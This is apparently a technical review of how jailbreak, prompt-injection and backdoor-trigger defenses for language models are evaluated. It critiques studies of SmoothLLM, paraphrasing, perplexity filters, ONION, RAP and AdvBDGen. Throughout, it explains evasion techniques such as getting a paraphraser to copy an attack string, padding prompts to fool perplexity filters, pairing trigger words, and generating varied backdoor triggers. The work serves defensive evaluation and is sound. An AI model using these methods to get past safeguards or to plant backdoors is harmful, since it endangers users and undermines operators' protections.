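Testing one adapted attack was not enough here. As the last column shows, AutoDAN-Turbo without any adaptation beat adapted PAIR by 15 to 26 points on three of the four models. The adapted attack's ASR on those models was therefore lower than the highest already in the paper, so it doesn't show how well a determined attacker could do. The lack of gradients doesn't explain why Lin and colleagues left AutoDAN-Turbo unadapted, because it ran against GPT-3.5, whose weights aren't public.

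A stronger test would start with AutoDAN-Turbo and include the defense in its objective. The attacker would run each candidate through the disruption and repair steps several times and keep the ones the model refuses least often. The refusal rate is a more useful signal than the final vote, because a candidate that improves from zero to four successful copies in ten still loses the vote.

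## Test a defense that paraphrases the prompt

SmoothLLM changes only a few characters of the prompt, but a paraphraser can replace every word as long as it keeps the meaning. An adaptive attacker can therefore either use an attack that depends on its meaning rather than its exact wording, or get the paraphraser to copy the attack verbatim.

### What a paraphrase removes

A GCG suffix depends on its exact tokens, and a paraphraser is unlikely to reproduce gibberish token by token. Neel Jain and colleagues proposed the defense in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, where it cut GCG's ASR from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, another open chat model. Without any suffix, the same harmful requests succeeded 5% and 31% of the time. Paraphrasing therefore removed almost all of the suffix's effect but left the harmful request intact. On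 Alpaca, which complied with 95% of the bare requests, the ASR under paraphrase was still 88%.

Paraphrasing doesn't always remove the suffix. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. The paraphrase dropped the suffix in only 17 cases and turned the gibberish into a readable instruction in the other 83, most often to give the answer in a certain format or as code. They then showed people the model's answer to an original GCG prompt alongside two paraphrases, one of that prompt and one of a prompt with a different suffix. People picked the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the readable version seems to capture some of what the suffix meant to the model. This suggests another attack, in which the attacker searches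 for a suffix that the paraphraser turns into a strong semantic jailbreak.

A semantic jailbreak is much harder to remove by paraphrasing because the attack is part of the prompt's meaning. For example, if a prompt asks for an answer in the voice of a fictional character, a paraphrase can't remove the character without changing the user's request. A faithful paraphrase keeps the character, so it can stop the attack only if the model's compliance also depended on the original wording.

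A paraphraser might also help the attacker by toning down a blunt request enough that a model as sensitive to phrasing as OpenAI's o3 answers it. Pratap and colleagues offer this explanation for why ASR rose under semantic smoothing, from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite. But these increases are weak evidence, because both are smaller than the 13-point shift on Phi-4 under a filter that flagged nothing. In Jain and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, paraphrasing never turned a failed attack into a successful one.

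### More rewriting stops more attacks and spoils more requests

Ji and colleagues designed semantic smoothing, which works like SmoothLLM but votes over rewritten copies of the prompt instead of copies with typos. They tried seven kinds of rewrite, from correcting the spelling to summarizing. The table shows some of their results on Vicuna-13B. The first two columns of ASRs come from replaying prompts that had already broken the undefended model. For the third, they ran PAIR directly against each defended model. The last column is accuracy on an instruction-following test.

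| Rewrite | GCG, replayed | PAIR, replayed | PAIR, run against the defense | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
| Correct the spelling | 14% | 52% | 68% | 42.9% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 64% | 40.7% |
| Translate | 8% | 46% | 72% | 30.1% |
| Summarize | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% |
| Random choice of the seven | 8% | 44% | 58% | 30.7% |
| Learned choice of the seven | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% |

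Spelling correction barely changes a fluent prompt, so it does little harm but stops few PAIR attacks that can adjust to it. Summarizing stops many more because it can cut the fictional setting that a PAIR prompt depends on, but it also cuts details that ordinary users care about. A rewrite that reduces accuracy more doesn't always stop more attacks. Translation reduced accuracy nearly as much as summarizing but stopped far fewer PAIR attacks.

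Paraphrasing lowers answer quality partly because the paraphraser sometimes fails to paraphrase. Jain and colleagues measured a 10% to 15% drop in answer quality from a single paraphrase by ChatGPT. Occasionally ChatGPT answered the user's question instead of rewording it, so Vicuna received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

The learned choice appears to avoid the trade-off, with the lowest ASRs in the table and almost no loss of accuracy. A small network picks the rewrites for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it on GCG and PAIR attacks and on ordinary instructions, rewarding refusals of the attacks and correct answers to the instructions. It learned to favor summarizing and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and verb-tense changes for everything else. The defense therefore depends on how well the network detects attacks. A jailbreak that the network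 treats as an ordinary instruction will mostly get light edits, and spelling correction alone let through 68% of adjusted PAIR attacks. Ji and colleagues didn't test an attack aimed at the network.

A similar design has failed without anyone attacking the detector. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) first built a defense that paraphrased only the prompts a classifier judged risky and marked them as untrusted data. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then dropped the classifier and accepted the drawbacks of treating every prompt as suspicious.

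On Vicuna, running PAIR against the learned choice raised its ASR from 20% with replayed prompts to 34%, although the undefended rate was lower in that test. The ASR fell from 24% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 28% to 20% on GPT-3.5. An attacker can always replay old prompts, so the adaptive figures for those two models understate what was already possible. PAIR adjusts to the replies it gets, but Ji and colleagues gave it no information about the rewriting. They also ran no adaptive version of GCG, the attack their defense stops best.

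### The Purple Problem

When a jailbreak gets past a defense, it's often unclear whether the defense failed or the judge used an odd definition of "unsafe". *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removes the second possibility by defining an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions that tend to bring up the word "purple", such as what color red and blue make, and kept 285 for testing. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama-2-chat and an instruction-tuned Llama. Before any defense, the models avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions. After fine-tuning on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, all three avoided it on every test question.

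To attack the fine-tuned models, they optimized GCG suffixes on ten training questions to make the answers begin with "Purple". The models then avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. They used these suffixes as the standard attack to test further defenses, all of which were added to the fine-tuned models. The table gives the defense rate, which is the share of attacked questions that the system answered without the word.

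| Added defense | Standard suffixes | Adapted, Llama | Adapted, Vicuna | Adapted, Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 99.6–100% | 10.2% | 37.5% | 17.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% | 6.7% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |

Against standard suffixes, paraphrasing with ChatGPT failed as a defense on at most one question in 285. Kim and colleagues adapted the attack without any new optimization by adding a plain-English request to leave the existing suffix unchanged. The defense relies on the paraphraser treating the whole prompt as text to reword, but a paraphraser that follows instructions may follow the ones in that text.

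Jain and colleagues had proposed a different attack, which optimizes one string to break the target model and a second to make the paraphraser output the first. They showed that the second step could work on Llama 2, but thought it would be hard without access to the paraphraser's weights. Kim and colleagues' attack worked without access to the weights of the paraphraser, ChatGPT, although they needed the target's weights to make the suffix.

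The attack gets past the perplexity filter by putting a passage of plain prose, repeated five times, in front of the question. This lowered the average so much that almost all the attacks had lower perplexity than any natural prompt. Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped the attack. This conclusion is too strong, because a filter that also blocked unusually low scores would have caught nearly all of them. The attacker could still beat a whole-prompt filter by adding less padding, but padding doesn't help against a filter that scores the prompt in windows.

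Adversarial training isn't an input defense, but it failed in the same way. Kim and colleagues appended ten suffixes to half of the training questions and fine-tuned the models further. The retrained models then had a defense rate of 100% against ten new suffixes, but GCG had optimized those suffixes against the models before this training. Suffixes optimized against the retrained models cut the rate to between 0% and 8.7%. The training did make the attack harder. On the instruction-tuned Llama, GCG needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps to break the original model, at least 100 tokens and over 500 steps after fine-tuning, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after adversarial training. On Llama-2-chat, the first adaptive attempt failed, and the attack worked only once the researchers left the model's usual chat formatting out of the search.

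### Whether a harmless word says anything about real harms

Kim and colleagues argue that if defenses can't enforce a rule this simple, there is little hope for rules about bias or dangerous advice. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that is easy to state isn't necessarily easy to train into a neural network. As they point out, a one-line program that searches the answer for "purple" would solve the problem completely, but fine-tuning doesn't benefit from that simplicity. The models had also learned an arbitrary ban on a word that correct answers often needed, and the test can't show whether refusing to help with a crime is more or less deeply trained than that ban.

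The test is also easier for the attacker than a real attack in at least two ways. First, it succeeds as soon as one word appears, whereas a harmful answer has to stay on topic for paragraphs after a compliant opening. Second, a real attack also has to get past the paraphraser's own safety training, which a question about colors doesn't trigger. Jain and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and returned its refusal instead, which they credit for the lower attack success rate on Alpaca.

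But the paraphrase defense failed because the paraphraser copied the string, and whether it copies a string has little to do with what the string does afterward. The Purple Problem is therefore good evidence that the defense's central assumption is false, but poor evidence of how often a harmful request would succeed. The 10% and 37.5% figures are not reliable estimates for a real deployment.

### Eight defenses for tool-using agents

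Another way to avoid arguments about the judge is to count actions. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a payment service. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a product review, and succeeds if the agent carries it out. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on 100 such cases in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Adaptive attacks raised the ASR above 50% against every defense.

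Four of the eight defenses act on the incoming text. Three of these block suspicious text, using a fine-tuned classifier, a language model asked for a yes-or-no verdict, or a perplexity filter, and the fourth paraphrases the text. Three other defenses leave the attacker's text unchanged but add to the prompt around it, by putting delimiters around the tool's output, repeating the user's command after that output, or warning the agent to ignore outside commands. The eighth fine-tunes the agent. Zhan and colleagues tested all eight on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six on one built on Llama 3 8B.

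With no defense and no optimized string, the hidden instructions worked 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Zhan and colleagues also tested paraphrasing against instructions with added strings that GCG had optimized against the undefended agents. The ASR was 53% and 8%, almost the same as for the instructions alone, so paraphrasing removed only the effect of the strings. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern on Vicuna and Guanaco.

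The adapted attack carried out the two-step plan that Jain and colleagues had sketched. One string made the agent use the attacker's tool, and a second made the paraphraser return the first string and the instruction intact. The ASR rose to 79% on Vicuna and 54% on Llama. Against the perplexity filter, an attack based on Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN raised the ASR from 24% to 76% on Vicuna and from 22% to 61% on Llama. For the other two detectors, GCG was used to optimize for both evading detection and carrying out the attack. The fine-tuned classifier had caught 61% of the plain injections on each agent, but it caught 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

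The attackers had the weights of the agent and of every defense, including the paraphraser, which was the agent's own model. They also optimized a separate string for each case using the user's command, which someone planting a review on a shopping site wouldn't know. Zhan and colleagues set out to test the defenses against an attacker with full access, and all eight failed. They didn't test a weaker attacker, combine defenses, or measure how each defense affects ordinary users.

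### Later tests

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested paraphrasing on newer models and measured another outcome that is easy to count, how often an agent picks a particular tool. The agent chooses among five tools that do the same job, so each would be picked 20% of the time by chance. The attacker rewrites one tool's name and description to raise that rate. A language model proposes changes, checks how often the agent picks the tool, and repeats this for ten rounds. The defense has the agent's model rewrite every description in objective language.

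| Agent | No defense | Paraphrase, fixed attack | Paraphrase, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

Running the search against the defended agent recovered between a third and all of the attack's effect that paraphrasing had removed. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, because the adapted attack's figure is the best of ten rounds and the fixed attack's comes from a single rerun. The defense also leaves the tools' names unchanged, and Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly affect which tool the agent chooses.

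The paraphrase did much better against a crude boast added to the end of the description, cutting Grok's selection rate from 89.4% to 22.7%. It worked because the operator had instructed the paraphrasing model to remove boasts, which changes a tool description's meaning but loses nothing useful. A chatbot's operator can't give such a simple instruction, because a fictional setting may be a jailbreak or may be what a novelist wants help with.

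Results on jailbreaks are mixed, and most come from fixed attacks. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase jailbreaks that disguise the request with indirect framing or encoding. This lowered the attack success rate from 70.8% to 48.7% on Claude 3.5 and from 72.9% to 44.4% on Llama 3. The reduction may have occurred because rewording disrupts encoding more than indirect framing.

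Bayoumi and colleagues put a paraphraser in front of two open models and sent each 300 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set. The ASR on Qwen2.5-7B went from 34.0% to 31.3%, which could easily be chance. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 21.7% to 13.7%, probably not by chance. But the drop may have little to do with paraphrasing. A defense designed for prompt injection, which they say has nothing to act on in a direct jailbreak, reduced Llama's ASR even more, to 12.3%. Perhaps almost any change to the prompt makes this model refuse more often.

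They also gave an attacker ten attempts per request, revising the prompt after each failure. The attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 points on the systems they tested this way, which did not include Paraphrase.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) offers a better method, though for a different problem. The attacker plants a document for a search system to retrieve, and the defender paraphrases the user's query. Paraphrasing typically reduced the attack's success rate by less than 10%. The attacker then optimized the document to match the average of several paraphrases of the query and tested it on paraphrases not used in the optimization. The success rate matched or exceeded its original level.

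The defender in that experiment doesn't change the attacker's text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks. The procedure does carry over. The attacker averages over rewrites of the prompt, just as an attacker can average over typos against SmoothLLM. For semantic smoothing, the rewrites should come from the defense's own mix, including the network that chooses among them, so that the search can also find prompts that this network mistakes for ordinary ones. The evaluator should also check that each answer still serves the original request, because a search over paraphrases can drift toward a milder question that the model would have answered without an attack.

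## Test trigger detectors on more than rare words

Most trigger detectors come from research on classifiers, small models that assign a text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The first backdoor attacks on text classifiers mostly inserted a rare, meaningless word or a fixed sentence, and the first detectors looked for signs of such insertions. Later attacks used triggers without those signs, so a detector's results depend heavily on which triggers its designers tested it on.

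### What each detector measures

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, score each word of a text by how much perplexity falls when they remove it:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i,$$

where *p*₀ is the perplexity of the whole text under GPT-2 and *p_i* is its perplexity without word *i*. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

Suppose the trigger is the made-up word "zindle" and the prompt is "The evening train zindle was late again and very crowded." With invented perplexities, and 320 for the whole sentence, some of the scores are:

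| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| zindle | 90 | 230 |
| evening | 290 | 30 |
| crowded | 305 | 15 |
| was | 410 | −90 |

At a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "zindle", and the model receives an ordinary sentence.

Across five attacks and three datasets, ONION lowered the ASR by an average of 56 points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. On film reviews, it cut the ASR of a rare-word trigger against BERT, a language model from 2018, from 100% to 38%. It missed the trigger in 222 of 912 poisoned reviews, and all 222 attacks succeeded. When it deleted the trigger, 18% of the reviews still got the attacker's label, some presumably through ordinary classification errors. ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review. The classifier correctly labeled about 90% of the clean reviews that ONION left unchanged and about 82% of those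 it edited, although reviews with rare words may be harder to classify anyway.

ONION responds to words that are out of place, whether or not they are rare. On news articles, it cut the ASR from 100% to 13% when the triggers were common words inserted at random, but only to 52% when they were rare words.

The score also shrinks as the text gets longer, because perplexity depends on the average loss per token. If each word is one token, "zindle" adds about 17 to the total loss of the sentence above. If it added the same amount to a 230-word review with the same average loss, its score would be about 5 instead of 230. This may be why *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found that ONION offered no protection on a dataset of full-length film reviews.

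ONION does not use the backdoored model. Other detectors change the input and measure how that model's output responds. The simplest ones delete or mask each word in turn and look for a sharp change in the probability of the predicted label. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) describes one such defense, BDDR, which then uses BERT to replace suspicious words. These detectors assume that the trigger lies in one or a few words.

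STRIP, first proposed for images, repeatedly mixes an input with other inputs and measures how much the predictions vary. In a simplified version with ten mixed copies, a clean review might come out positive six times and negative four times, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. A review with a strong trigger might get the attacker's label all ten times, for an entropy of zero. STRIP flags inputs with low entropy, so it detects a trigger only if the trigger survives the mixing and keeps forcing the same output.

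Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, start from a similar observation but use a single change. They construct a perturbation word *w* that noticeably lowers the probability of the attacker's target label *y_T* on clean text, and then compute

$$\delta(x) = p(y_T \mid x) - p(y_T \mid x + w).$$

If the word lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.70 on a clean review, δ is 0.25. If the review contains a trigger and the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, δ is 0.01, and RAP flags the review. RAP needs only two runs of the model per input, while ONION needs one run of GPT-2 for every word. RAP assumes only that the trigger's effect is harder to disturb than the model's ordinary predictions, so the trigger doesn't have to look odd.

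Back-translation doesn't detect anything. It sends every input through another language in the hope that the trigger won't survive the trip.

### From rare words to sentence structure

An attacker can weaken ONION without choosing a subtler trigger, by putting two trigger words side by side. In the example, suppose a second made-up word, "morble", also activates the backdoor, and the attacker puts it next to "zindle", raising the perplexity to 400. Removing "zindle" lowers the perplexity to 280, for a score of 120, while removing "morble" lowers it to 320, for a score of 80. ONION deletes "zindle" but leaves "morble". *BadPre* (2021) reports that ONION usually removed only one of two adjacent trigger words and that most of the poisoned sentences got through, even at a threshold strict enough to cause many false positives. The attacker can pair the words when writing the prompt, long after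 the poisoning.

A second pass would catch "morble", which would then score 190. Qi, Chen and colleagues had tried a more thorough method, a genetic algorithm that searches for the best set of words to delete together. Against a single rare-word trigger in film reviews, it cut the ASR by 82 points instead of 62, but lowered accuracy by 6.6 points instead of 0.9.

When the trigger is a whole sentence, ONION's word scores stop being useful. If the attacker inserts "I had tea at noon", removing "tea" leaves broken English, so perplexity probably rises and "tea" gets a negative score. ONION may still delete a few words, but the remaining words can be enough to activate the backdoor.

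In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a rare grammatical structure as the trigger instead of inserted text. They used a paraphrasing program to rewrite training sentences in this structure, which puts a subordinate clause at the front, and gave the rewritten sentences the attacker's label. To activate the backdoor, the attacker rewrites a new sentence the same way. The table shows the ASRs for BERT on film reviews. The last row shows how much accuracy a model with no backdoor lost under each defense.

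| Trigger | No defense | ONION | Back-translation | Recast in a common structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% | 49.9% | 58.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy lost | | 0.9 points | 7.1 points | 10.2 points |

ONION had no effect on the syntactic trigger because perplexity no longer separated poisoned text from clean text. The average perplexity was 224 for ordinary reviews, 302 for those with a rare word, 249 for those with an inserted sentence, and 187 for those rewritten with the syntactic trigger. Qi, Li and colleagues had discarded paraphrases with very high perplexity, which partly explains the low average for the rewritten reviews. Back-translation did little because a translator can change most of the words and still keep the order of the clauses.

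Results for the fixed sentence varied much more between datasets. With ONION in place, the attack's ASR was still 81% on film reviews but only 37% on news articles. The sentence was a remark about watching a movie in the reviews and an unrelated proverb in the news articles. ONION probably detected the proverb's words more easily because they didn't fit the topic. An evaluator who tests only an off-topic sentence may overrate the detector.

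The last defense in the table uses the same paraphrasing program to recast every input in a very common sentence structure. Qi, Li and colleagues designed it to remove their own trigger, and consider both this defense and back-translation impractical because they reduce accuracy. A poisoner who expected this defense could use the common structure as the trigger. When Qi, Li and colleagues tried that, its ASR was 88.9% with no defense. They didn't test the defense against this trigger, but recasting every input in that structure might activate the backdoor on harmless text.

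That 88.9% also raises doubts about what the model had learned. About 32% of the training reviews already had the common structure. If the structure alone were the trigger, the model should have labeled most negative reviews with that structure as positive. Assuming half the reviews were negative, its accuracy on clean text should then have dropped by about 16 points. Its clean-text accuracy was 86.6%, less than four points below the accuracy with the rarest structure. The model may have learned to recognize some other pattern in the paraphrasing program's output.

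*Rethink Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing* (Shen, 2022) argues more broadly that the trigger is not the main reason syntactic and style attacks have high ASRs. *Hidden Killer* counts every paraphrased review that gets the target label, including any that an unpoisoned model would also have mislabeled because the paraphrase garbled the meaning. An evaluator should therefore run the same triggered texts through a model trained without the poison, and test the backdoored model on paraphrases from the same program that lack the trigger structure. Without these controls, a high ASR after a defense may not mean that the defense missed a trigger.

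Syntactic triggers are also harder for some detectors than for others. STRIP's mixing may destroy the sentence structure, so the altered copies behave like clean ones and STRIP misses the attack. RAP adds one word and leaves most of the structure intact, so it could still work if the trigger strongly influences the output. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) tries to exploit this by replacing tokens and checking how the prediction changes.

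### Writing style and word substitution

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) creates a style trigger by rewriting sentences in a different style while keeping their meaning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives the Bible and poetry as example styles, and says the attack has a success rate above 90% and strongly resists ONION. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) proposes a similar attack, partly because defenses can remove inserted words.

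ONION's word-by-word score fails here because no single word accounts for the style. If a whole prompt is in archaic English, deleting one archaic word leaves it nearly as unusual as before. But a style trigger may still be noticeable, because the style has to be rare in ordinary prompts to keep harmless users from setting off the backdoor by accident. An operator could therefore look for prompts in rare styles. Back-translation might also work better on style than on syntax, since a translator may turn archaic phrasing into modern prose. An evaluator should test style and syntax triggers separately instead of grouping them as "stealthy."

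Learned word substitution replaces ordinary words with synonyms, and the poisoner trains the choice of synonyms together with the backdoor. *Hidden Killer* describes a synonym-based trigger as similarly hard to see. Each synonym fits its sentence fairly well, so removing it barely changes the perplexity, and ONION fails. If the backdoor responds to an overall pattern of synonyms, removing one may also barely change the model's output, in which case word-by-word masking fails too. Masking several words at once is a better test for such a trigger, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

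### Why classifier detectors transfer badly to chat models

STRIP and RAP both depend on a trigger that forces one label, but even a backdoored classifier doesn't have to behave that way. Miah and Bi (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor*, added a module to the model's architecture that injects random noise when it finds certain common words. On an emotion dataset, the trigger cut BERT's accuracy from 92.6% to 23.6% and raised the average entropy over repeated predictions from 0.04 to 2.48 bits. The trigger made predictions less stable, which is the opposite of what a detector looks for if it flags unusually stable predictions. Miah and Bi report that their attack also evades BDDR. But it requires the victim to run the attacker's code, so it is a different threat from poisoned data.

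A chat model outputs a long text instead of a label, so if the backdoor switches off refusal, RAP has no single target probability to measure. STRIP also has a problem because mixing two requests produces a different request, so the answers would vary whether or not a trigger was present. An evaluator could instead look for a missing refusal, as Yi and colleagues do. That would suit this backdoor, but not one that inserts a false claim into otherwise normal answers.

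Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama-2-7B with translation and question-answering data. They screened the training data before fine-tuning, so their results don't directly measure input defenses. Their backdoors also added a fixed malicious phrase to the answer, which should make detection easier than if the harmful output varied.

One of the methods rewrites an input and measures how similar the model's new answer is to its old one. On one translation dataset with syntactic triggers, it flagged clean examples more often (37.9%) than poisoned ones (13.0%). Chen and colleagues point out that a short malicious phrase barely affects the similarity score of a long answer. On question-answering data with syntactic triggers, the method flagged 85.0% of the poisoned examples, but also 49.5% of the clean ones.

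ONION caught every word-trigger example in the question-answering data, but it also flagged 58.7% of the clean examples. On the two translation datasets, its false positive rates were 76.5% and 85.4%. Chen and colleagues had set the threshold to zero, which treats any word as suspicious if removing it lowers the perplexity at all. Qi, Chen and colleagues had tuned a positive threshold on clean data to protect accuracy, so the 58.7% is a poor estimate of how often a tuned ONION would interfere with harmless prompts. The figure also counts whole examples, and discarding a training example loses more than deleting one word from a prompt. A fair comparison would vary the threshold and report both error rates at each setting. Chen and colleagues call ONION ineffective against stealthy attacks, but their comparison omits its results on syntactic and combination triggers.

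Back-translation shows another difference between cleaning training data and cleaning prompts. It removed 98% of one trigger, a particular pair of interjections, from the question-answering data, but after fine-tuning the ASR was still 96.7%, compared with 98.7% with no defense. The malicious answers were still in the data, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the reworded prompts may have become new triggers. When an operator back-translates a prompt before passing it to a finished model, the backdoor is already fixed and the translation only has to break its trigger, so the 96.7% result isn't evidence that back-translation fails as an input defense.

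Chen and colleagues' own method compares the training answers with those of a smaller model and groups the suspicious answers by their wording. It caught at least 95.9% of the poisoned question-answering examples with a false positive rate that rounds to zero. But it treats every group except the most varied one as poisoned, even if the data are clean, so it flagged 9.4% of the examples in question-answering data with no poison. It also depends on the repeated malicious phrase, so it would detect little if the backdoor made the model comply with different harmful requests.

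### Triggers in the model's own answers

*The Model Plants the Trigger*, published in October 2026, describes an attack that puts the trigger in the model's own answer instead of the user's text. The attacker first asks a harmless question that tends to make the model use a particular ordinary word. In the next turn, the attacker makes a plain harmful request. The backdoored model has learned to comply if the word appears in its previous answer and to refuse otherwise. A defense that checks only the user's text would miss the trigger.

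The paper tests this on four open models, each poisoned at three rates. The table gives the range of ASRs over all twelve backdoored models.

| Defense | ASR when the word appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8–100% |
| ONION | 84.2–100% |
| Back-translation | 71.0–100% |
| RAP | 81.6–100% |

These ASRs include only conversations in which the model had used the trigger word. In the main test, that was 22% to 65% of conversations, so the success rate across all attempts was much lower. The paper argues that a real attacker would pick better questions, and five hand-picked questions did produce the word in all 200 trials on every backdoored model. It therefore treats the conditional ASR as the overall one, which is reasonable, but it doesn't report how often the full attack worked with those five questions.

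The samples are also small. Each test set had 100 two-turn conversations, and some of the ASRs come from only a few dozen of them. The largest apparent effect of back-translation on DeepSeek-R1 is a drop from 95.8% to 74.4%. The 71.0% in the table is down from 83.8% without the defense. Judging from the paper's percentages, those last two figures appear to be 22 of 31 and 31 of 37 conversations, so the difference could easily be chance.

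It's also unclear whether the defenses were tested fairly. The paper describes ONION and back-translation as acting on an input sentence, and attributes their failure to their focus on the input side. If they processed only the user's messages, they were certain to fail, and the result doesn't measure how well they would detect the trigger word. Running them on the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers, would be a better test. ONION would probably still miss an ordinary word used naturally, but back-translation might replace it with a synonym and break the trigger. RAP's result is harder to interpret because the paper defines RAP by the probability of a target label and doesn't explain what replaces that label in a chat model.

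An evaluator should therefore list everything the model reads before it answers and record which parts the defense checks. Even that may not be enough. *The Model Plants the Trigger* also cites backdoors that activate at a certain turn of the conversation or when the input reaches a certain length, so there may be no suspicious text in any message.

### Several fixed triggers are still fixed

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests a backdoor removal method on a rare word, a fixed phrase and the syntactic trigger from *Hidden Killer*. This is a much better test than using three rare words, because a method that looks only for odd words should fail on the syntactic trigger. But all three attacks date from 2021 or earlier, so none was designed to evade this defense.

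Whether a trigger is adaptive depends on the detector. The syntactic trigger was designed to evade defenses that look for inserted text, so it is a demanding test for ONION. It is a weaker test for a detector whose designers already knew about syntactic triggers. Papers that propose new triggers can make a similar mistake by testing them against defenses that weren't designed to catch them. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) notes that ONION wasn't designed for triggers based on abstract features of text, and that a stricter test of such triggers needs defenses aimed at whole sentences.

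Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, propose DAN, a detector that uses the model's internal features, and also test it against an attacker who adjusts those features while training the backdoor. They report that DAN withstands this attack. For RAP, the equivalent attacker would train the backdoor so that the perturbation word lowers the target probability as much on triggered text as on clean text. Adding more rare words, sentences and styles to the evaluation doesn't test for this, because none of those triggers was trained to be as sensitive to the perturbation word as clean text is.

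## Test with triggers trained to survive paraphrase, masking and detection

The poisoners in most of these studies picked a trigger by hand and then checked which defenses missed it. A poisoner who expects a defense can instead train the trigger to survive it. They can vary the trigger with the prompt, so that a filter has no fixed string to find. They can spread its effect over the wording, so that paraphrasing or masking removes only part of it. They can also train the model to produce normal-looking activations on triggered prompts, which helps against detectors that read those activations.

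Few published tests show a trigger surviving a defense it was trained against. Some triggers survived only because of properties they happened to have, and an evaluator who treats them as the worst case will overrate the defense.

Triggers that vary with the prompt are older than the attacks on chat models. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) uses a generative model to paraphrase each poisoned text, and that model's writing style is the trigger. Across five datasets, the paraphrases had an average perplexity of 42, compared with about 152 for a syntactic trigger and 146 for a back-translation trigger. An operator who paraphrases every prompt as a defense might add the trigger to harmless text if they use the same generative model.

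### AdvBDGen: a trigger written for each prompt

*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) attacks preference data, in which people mark one of two answers as better. The attacker rewrites some prompts and swaps which answer is marked as better, but can't edit the answers and doesn't have the target model's weights. The backdoored model gives harmful answers that fit the request.

Pathmanathan and colleagues train a language model to rewrite prompts while keeping their meaning. A strong model should be able to learn to tell the rewritten prompts from the originals, because a target model can't learn a trigger it can't recognize. A weak model should fail to learn the same distinction, which rules out obvious triggers. When they left out the weak model, the rewriter added the same phrase to every prompt.

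Both models eventually learned to recognize the triggers, the strong one sooner. The method therefore finds triggers that models learn slowly. A defender with enough labeled examples could probably train a detector for them, but defenders rarely have such examples.

Poisoning 3% of the fine-tuning data gave an ASR of 46%. Triggers developed with one model also worked on two others, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Pathmanathan and colleagues used the rewriter to produce 100 new versions of each of 512 test prompts. Where the original trigger had worked, 40% to 60% of the new versions also worked, compared with 10% to 20% for a baseline that paraphrased prompts in a set style.

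The highest success rates in that range, around 60%, came from a sampling setting where only 10% of the versions were distinct. When nearly all of them were distinct, 41% to 46% worked.

That is still enough to change what a poisoner can do after the model's release. A poisoner who uses AdvBDGen can keep generating new versions of the trigger until some pass the filter, which isn't possible with a fixed trigger. If each version that passes has an independent 45% chance of working, five of them give a 95% chance that at least one works.

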